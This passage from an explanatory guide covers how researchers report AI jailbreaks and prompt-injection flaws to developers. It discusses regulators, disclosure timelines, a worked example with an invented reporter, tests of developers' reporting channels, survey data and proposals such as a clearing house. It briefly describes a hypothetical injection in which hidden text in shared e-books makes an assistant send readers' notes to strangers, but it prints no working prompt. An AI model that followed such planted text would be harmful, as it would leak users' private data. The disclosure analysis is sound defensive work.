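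The AI Office has far more power than its Californian counterpart. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes powers of inspection, fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for most infringements, and periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Authorities must take complaints "into account" in their supervision (EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 85*), but this doesn't guarantee that they will investigate each one. A complaint makes more sense for a developer that repeatedly breaks its obligations than for a flaw that needs fixing this month. It should not include a working attack, because files sent through the downstream channel, at least, can reach national authorities, outside experts and the company under complaint.

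The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models, often before release, and advises the government. Its account of its work mentions no route for public reports and no power to order fixes. *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that one of the institute's scientists and an official at the National Cyber Security Centre welcomed developers' bounties for safeguard bypasses, but neither was offering to take reports. The institute works closely with AI companies, so a researcher who knows someone there might get a serious finding heard, though this route has the same weaknesses as any other personal contact.

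According to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*, a 2016 French law gives legal protection to people who report vulnerabilities in good faith, but only if they report to the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, and to nobody else. Someone who has already written to a developer may have lost that protection, so anyone reporting from France should consider going to ANSSI before step 1.

### Whether to publish

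Publishing a report can force an answer, as it seems to have done with Flesch's crawler report and the transcription report to OpenAI. The transcription case also shows a risk of publishing, since the suspected leak turned out to be a false alarm.

Publication can also spread a working attack. Customers of conventional software can often protect themselves by installing an update or switching something off, but users of a hosted model can't patch it. They can stop uploading private files if the product leaks data, or disconnect their email if attackers are hijacking an agent. If the flaw is a jailbreak, users can usually do nothing, and the details are most useful to people who want to misuse the model. Stanford CRFM adds that publishing before a fix is riskier when a flaw transfers between models, because one prompt may work on several companies' products.

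For a jailbreak, then, the main benefit of publishing is pressure on the developer, and the pressure comes from the facts of the case. A reporter can safely publish most of them:

- the product, the version and the dates of testing
- the general kind of harm, and how often the flaw appeared in how many runs
- the dates of every message to the developer, and what came back
- what users can do to protect themselves, if anything
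- any other explanation that the reporter hasn't been able to rule out

The prompt, the transcripts and the name of the technique should stay private. A skilled reader may need only the name to rebuild the attack. CERT/CC similarly advises people whose cases it declines to explain the problem and how users can protect themselves, but to withhold any working demonstration that others could misuse.

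To prove later what they knew, a reporter can also publish a cryptographic hash of the full report, which is a short string calculated from the file. The hash reveals nothing useful about a long document, but anyone who later receives the file can repeat the calculation to confirm that the file hasn't changed.

There is no agreed waiting time. The consultancy RCE Security publishes immediately if a vendor hasn't responded within 14 days, because in its experience 95% of vendors that are silent for that long probably won't answer (RCE Security's *Disclosure Policy*). Two weeks seems too short for a jailbreak, because a large developer may take longer than that to work out which team should handle the report.

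OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) allows the company to publish flaws in other companies' software without their consent if they can't be reached, don't respond or seem unlikely to act. It also allows OpenAI to go to CERTs or CISA instead of the vendor. A researcher whose report to OpenAI has gone unanswered could fairly ask for the same freedom. But the policy gives no one else these rights, and OpenAI still asks reporters in its bounty rules to wait for authorisation.

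HackerOne is stricter and requires reporters to get the programme's explicit approval before they publish any details, even if the company rejected the report. They can request disclosure only once a report is closed, so a report the company leaves open can't become public through the platform. Reporters who publish anyway may lose the reward, the safe harbour and their HackerOne account. That might be worth it for a serious flaw, but they should get legal advice first.

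Both platforms also object to threats of disclosure. Outside the platforms, the fairest approach is to give the developer a publication date and a draft, and ask for corrections.

### A calendar for one report

Suppose Lena Brandt's report to Tern describes a prompt she found that gets Marlow to answer dangerous questions, and she knows of nobody who has misused it. She hasn't signed any agreement, and Tern's policy doesn't require her to get the company's consent before publishing.

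| Day | Date in 2026 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monday 21 September | Brandt files the report through Tern's form and gets an automatic acknowledgement with a case number |
| 3 | Thursday 24 September | No human has replied after three business days. She checks Tern's policy and security.txt file, and the form is the right channel |
| 9 | Wednesday 30 September | She asks for an update in the same thread |
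| 16 | Wednesday 7 October | She writes to Tern's security address with the case number, and sends Dr Varga her short message |
| 23 | Wednesday 14 October | She asks CERT/CC to coordinate. She has just found that the prompt also works on Quill, an invented rival, and reports it to Quill's developer the same day |
| 25 | Friday 16 October | CERT/CC accepts the case and contacts both companies |
| 44 | Wednesday 4 November | She asks CERT/CC for news. Nobody has come to harm, so she has no incident to report to California |
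| 63 | Monday 23 November | She sends CERT/CC and both companies a draft of her statement and asks for corrections |
| 70 | Monday 30 November | She publishes the statement without the prompt |

The last date is 45 days after CERT/CC first contacted Tern. If CERT/CC had declined the case, Brandt could have given Tern the same date herself. If Tern had written in November with a believable date for a fix, she would have had good reason to wait until then. If she had reported through HackerOne, she would have requested mediation on day 16 instead of writing to Dr Varga, and could not have published on day 70 without Tern's approval.

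Her statement might read:

> On 21 September I told Tern that a single prompt can make Marlow 2.3 answer dangerous questions that Tern's usage policy forbids. The prompt worked in 31 of 40 runs. I followed up on 30 September and 7 October, and CERT/CC contacted Tern on 16 October. Nobody at Tern has replied to me. I don't know whether anyone else has found the prompt, and I'm not publishing it. Readers who use Marlow for books don't need to do anything.

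She leaves out Quill, because its developer has replied and is still working on a fix.

A flaw that people are already exploiting needs a timetable measured in hours. Suppose instead that strangers are hiding text in shared e-books, and that the text makes Marlow send them readers' private notes.

| Time | What Brandt does |
|---|---|
| First hour | Reports to Tern's security contact with "active exploitation" in the subject line, attaches evidence of the abuse, and warns any other company she knows to be affected |
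| 4 hours | Tries Tern's other official channels, including the phone, gives the case number to an employee, and asks CERT/CC for help |
| 24 hours | Sends Tern and CERT/CC a draft warning, with the time she plans to publish it |
| 48 hours | Publishes the warning, which tells readers to turn off shared books and leaves out the hidden text |

CERT/CC and OpenAI both treat active exploitation as a reason to publish early, but neither says how many hours to wait. The 48-hour figure is a judgement based on how long CERT/CC usually needs to respond. Brandt could publish sooner if the thefts were spreading quickly, because readers can stop them by changing one setting. If criminals were using a jailbreak instead, readers would have no setting to change, and a public warning might attract more people to the attack. In that case, she would do better to keep pressing the developers and CERT/CC, and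 to call the police if anyone was in danger.

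## How to judge whether a developer's channel works

A reporter can avoid some of these delays by checking a channel before relying on it. The check takes less than an hour and needs only the developer's public pages. It also helps anyone comparing developers, such as an official, a journalist or a company choosing a model to build on.

### Six tests

An outsider can answer these questions without knowing anyone at the company:

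- Can a stranger find the channel within minutes? The places to start are the company's website and its security.txt file. Two official pages with different addresses for the same kind of finding count against the developer.
- Does the channel accept safety flaws as well as security vulnerabilities? It is worth reading the exclusions first, because a policy may welcome reports about AI in its introduction and rule out jailbreaks further down.
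- Does the reporter get an acknowledgement and a case number? Following up is much harder without them.
- Does the developer state response times? A useful commitment gives one number of days for the first human reply and another for a decision.
- Can the reporter publish later? If publication needs the developer's consent and there is no deadline, the developer can postpone it forever.
- Does the developer count results in public? The number of rewards is a start, but the number of reports received and the time taken to fix them are more informative.

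The second test matters most to someone reporting a jailbreak, because a channel that excludes jailbreaks is no use to them no matter how quickly the developer replies.

A channel can meet the last test, a public record, without revealing anything dangerous. Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, publishes a list of the reports it has sent to vendors. Each entry gives the vendor, the product, the report date and the day its 90-day deadline expires, without technical details. A group of jailbreak researchers could keep a similar list without any developer's cooperation, if their agreements allowed it. Companies can also publish totals. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, for instance, counts 130 reports and $1.6 million in rewards from one event on its cloud products.

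### The tests applied to Anthropic and OpenAI

The table applies the tests to two developers, using their own pages and, for the count of rewarded reports, OpenAI's listing on Bugcrowd.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | Yes for security. For jailbreaks, official pages give two different addresses | Yes for security. For jailbreaks, reporters must choose between a form and a private programme |
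| Accepts safety flaws | Yes, mostly by email | Yes, but the Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks |
| Acknowledges and tracks | Yes for security. No clear promise for emailed jailbreaks | Yes for the bounties. Unclear for the forms |
| States response times | Three business days to acknowledge a security report, no figure for a fix | Three business days to acknowledge a security report. None in the Safety Bug Bounty's announcement |
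| Allows publication | Security: after written confirmation, with no deadline. Biological jailbreaks: only with consent | Security: after authorisation, with a target of 90 days. Biological jailbreaks: only with consent |
| Counts results in public | No totals on its policy page | Number of rewarded security reports only |

Both companies do well on security vulnerabilities and much worse on jailbreaks. The main exception is Anthropic's open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

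Some commitments are also vaguer than they appear. Anthropic promises its best efforts to confirm a plan for fixing a security flaw "within an established timeline", but doesn't say how long that is. OpenAI gives no time limit for transferring a misdirected report between its two bounties.

The tests measure what a developer promises, which can be very different from what it does. OpenAI promised a prompt first response in its rules at the time Flesch spent a week trying to reach a human. An outsider can easily check whether a developer responds promptly by sending a genuine question about scope and seeing how long the answer takes. A fake report would be a bad way to check, because it would take a reviewer's time away from real ones.

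### What 264 vendors accept

The broadest study of these policies, by Piao and colleagues, used data up to August 2025 and covered 264 AI companies from product lists published by the research firm Gartner. It found that 96 companies (36%) had no reporting channel and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among companies that provide models, 48% mentioned AI risks and 8% had no channel.

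The researchers then counted how often those 48 policies placed each kind of AI flaw in or out of scope:

| Kind of flaw | Times mentioned | Times in scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreak | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented information) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

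The percentages are based on small numbers. If one more of the 11 policies had accepted jailbreaks, the share would have risen from 27% to 36%. More strikingly, only three of 264 companies, about 1%, publicly said they accepted jailbreaks. Others may accept them without saying so. For example, the developer of the programming tool Cursor has fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code, although its policy doesn't mention AI.

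Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three profiles:

- Proactive (46 companies, 17%): they explain how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, give detailed guidance. Another 29 simply add AI to their existing lists, and eight, including OpenAI, send AI problems to a separate, unpaid channel.
- Silent (115 companies, 44%): they accept reports but don't mention AI.
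- Restrictive (103 companies, 39%): 96 have no channel and seven explicitly refuse reports about AI.

These profiles are a poor guide for someone who wants to report a jailbreak. Google and Meta are among the most supportive companies in the study, yet both exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. "Restrictive" is also a harsh label for a group that consists mostly of companies without a channel, some of which may be young firms that haven't set one up. The data are more than a year old. OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty seven months after the data end and would probably be described differently today.

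The study does show that the test on response times separates good policies from poor ones. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 65% made some commitment on response times, compared with 31% of the others. The study also found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents linked to these companies, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The incidents come from a database that relies heavily on news coverage, which probably favours these problems over security breaches that get little publicity.

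### Why developers exclude jailbreaks

Google gave the fullest explanation for leaving jailbreaks out of its bug bounty program in 2024, a year after it began paying for reports of flaws in generative AI. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* lists three reasons. Jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, so their impact is hard to assess. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are duplicates, which matters when only the first reporter gets paid. Finally, a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be impossible.

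Google also described how hard AI flaws are to reproduce in general. If a reviewer repeats a prompt and the flaw doesn't appear, the reviewer may have made a mistake, the report may be wrong, or the flaw may appear only once in a hundred attempts. Google's *How we’re securing the AI frontier* later directed people with concerns about content to the feedback tools in its products, because these tools record details such as the model version.

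Some of these reasons are better than others. The point about the user's own session works for a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear, but not for one that helps someone make a weapon, because the victims are outside the session. The difficulty with duplicates is a reason not to pay for every report, but a developer can still read reports it doesn't pay for. The argument for recording technical details is sound, and a reporting form could collect them by asking for a session identifier.

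The remaining disagreement is about how long a fix takes. Google expects long-term work, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave say some defences can quickly block a whole class of jailbreaks. The Fable 5 episode supports their view. Anthropic added a new classifier and had the model back online less than three weeks after its suspension, though users with harmless coding requests were worse off.

But Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite evidence that supports Google's case. Research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, using combinations of simple public techniques. A developer that blocks one technique may therefore have many more to deal with. Both sides can be right, because a developer can often block a known technique quickly but needs much longer to make the model resistant to unknown ones. A reporting channel is worthwhile even if it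 only helps developers block known techniques, since attackers can find these simple combinations too.

### The load on triage teams

Accepting more kinds of report means more work for the people who check them, and some teams already can't cope with what they receive. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting product vulnerabilities through its Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays for reports of flaws in free software that Google releases, such as the programming language Go. Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) quotes Google's reason: "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid".

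Google had already warned in March of a surge of AI-generated reports that included imaginary and trivial bugs, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). The pause applies only to the open-source programme and doesn't affect reports sent before October. Google is directing researchers to its other programmes in the meantime and has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

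Other recipients have also stopped accepting reports. HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared scheme that rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) attributes the pause to AI producing reports faster than the recipients could read them and fix the flaws. Valid reports add to the workload too, since each one requires a fix. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool built into much other software, had already left their bounty programme in January because of the number of reports. curl (2026) then announced that it would handle no vulnerability reports during July, whether they came through HackerOne or by email.

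A stated time for a human decision is more useful than a stated time for a reply, because a program can acknowledge reports that nobody has checked. Suppose a team can check 40 reports a day and receives 35. If the number received doubles to 70, the backlog grows by 30 a day and reaches 600 after 20 working days. A valid report that arrives then will wait 15 working days for its turn, though the developer may still meet its promise to acknowledge reports within three days.

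Developers could reduce the load without refusing whole categories of flaw. Piao and colleagues found two companies whose policies set rules for researchers' use of AI, such as requiring them to disclose it. Banning AI use would go too far, since Liu and colleagues found that maintainers confirmed bugs more often when AI had helped to reproduce them. Developers of hosted models also have an advantage over maintainers of open-source software. If a jailbreak report includes a session identifier, the developer can check its own logs for the conversation. That should make invented reports quicker to dismiss, although somebody still has to judge how harmful a real conversation was.

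### Does fear of liability reward silence?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of liability keeps developers silent. That would be more troubling, because it would mean developers feel safer not engaging with reports at all.

There is little evidence for this. The quoted warning from legal scholars is about records that developers create themselves and doesn't mention reports from outsiders. OpenAI's testimony for the liability bill SB 3444 shows that it cared about liability for mass harm, but not that this concern affected how its staff answered reports. Neither source documents a developer ignoring a report for legal reasons.

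Fear of liability would be a better reason for having no channel than for leaving reports unanswered in an existing one. A report sent to an official address leaves a record even if nobody answers it, and the reporter keeps a copy. In court, a warning that the developer ignored could look worse than one it investigated.

Developers also accept security reports, which create much the same legal record. They may be more comfortable with these because they can usually fix the flaw and show that they did. Failing to fix a jailbreak for months after a warning would be harder to defend. So liability may partly explain how developers treat jailbreaks, but overloaded staff and the technical problems Google describes could explain the same silence.

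Failing to act on a report can also hurt a developer. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, says the US government restricted access to Fable 5 after Anthropic did not immediately fix the reported jailbreak and disable the model. This gives developers a reason to respond quickly to serious reports, at least when officials know about them. Internal emails released in a lawsuit would be much better evidence of whether legal advice discourages a quick response.

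### Public severity scales

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish the rubrics they use to grade jailbreaks, in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them. The most developed example is Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework. According to Quartz, the companies working on it include Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Anthropic intends each level of the framework to be several times more serious than the one below. The scoring rules are fairly specific. For example, a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, and one whose output is often wrong scores lower for capability gain, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the useful answers.

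A public scale takes little work to produce and would let a reporter dispute a grade. It doesn't settle who does the grading, though, which matters in cases like the Fable 5 jailbreak. Anthropic says less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, so on that evidence the jailbreak might score zero for capability gain and count as informational. But the US government considered it serious enough to restrict the model. Anthropic's rule that nobody may lower a score after the initial calculation doesn't resolve a dispute about that calculation.

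Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an appeal to an independent expert. Senior management would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and such decisions would appear in published statistics. The developer would presumably have to pay for these appeals, and each one would mean showing a dangerous jailbreak to another person.

The discoverability score could also create a bad incentive if developers used the total score to set rewards. Public techniques score higher than confidential ones, which makes sense for deciding how urgently to act, but a reporter who kept quiet could then earn less than one whose technique had leaked. Anthropic's cyber programme pays nothing, so it doesn't have this problem yet, but a paid programme would need to leave discoverability out of the reward.

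### Open all year, with narrower confidentiality

Developers could adopt two other proposals immediately. One is to keep programmes open all year and cover more kinds of harm. OpenAI and Anthropic now accept reports of biological jailbreaks all year, but both still require an application. A permanent programme costs more to staff than a campaign lasting a few weeks, and a developer that underestimates the work may have to pause the programme, as has happened recently.

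The other proposal is to narrow the non-disclosure agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable waiting period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers. This would take almost no resources. The main danger is that a general description might let a skilled reader rebuild the attack, so the agreement would need to specify how much detail is acceptable.

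Google already has a more relaxed policy for the AI flaws it accepts. It asks researchers for reasonable notice before they publish and time to fix the flaw, but doesn't try to control what they disclose, on the principle that "we buy bugs, not silence". This shows that a developer can pay for reports about AI without demanding permanent secrecy, although Google excludes jailbreaks, so its policy hasn't been tested on the hardest cases.

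### An independent clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's most ambitious proposal is an independent organisation that would receive jailbreak reports about every developer's models. It would work in four steps:

1. It checks who the reporter is and accepts the report under limited confidentiality terms.
2. It grades the jailbreak on a common scale, with help from outside specialists.
3. It notifies every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and sets an embargo while they work on a fix.
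4. After the embargo, it helps the reporter publish, pays a reward, and adds the case to public statistics on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long each developer takes to fix them.

With a clearing house, a reporter would send one report instead of several, no single developer could suppress it, and the public would get the figures that developers don't publish. CERT/CC already does similar work for software, but its scoring system can underrate jailbreaks, so the clearing house would need its own severity scale.

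Participating developers would fund the rewards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say who would pay for the staff, the specialists and the secure storage, which could easily cost more than the rewards. At Anthropic's current maximum of $35,000, rewards for a hundred universal jailbreaks would cost $3.5 million. Companies of this size can afford that. Google's bug bounty programme paid out $17 million in 2025, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. However, if a model has hundreds of universal jailbreaks made from the same few techniques, the clearing house could spend millions on near-duplicates. Like Google, it would have to decide which ones are new.

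Each way to fund the running costs has a drawback. Developers could threaten to withdraw their funding if the grades were embarrassing, though a fixed levy agreed several years in advance would make that harder. Government funding would mean the organisation didn't depend on the companies for money, but it might make foreign developers reluctant to join. Charitable grants would avoid both problems but could end after a year or two.

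The clearing house would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks for the most capable models, making it an obvious target for criminals and intelligence services. It could limit the damage from a break-in by deleting prompts once developers had fixed them, but then it couldn't test whether old jailbreaks worked on new models. Notifying every developer at once also creates more copies of the prompts, and the slowest developer may ask for a longer embargo while the others wait.

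Developers might also refuse to join to avoid being compared in the statistics. A company that encouraged reports could look less safe than one that discouraged them. The comparison would be fairer if the statistics included the number of reports received and the time taken to fix the problems, alongside the number of jailbreaks. The developers with the weakest channels would have the least reason to join voluntarily, so governments or large customers could require membership.
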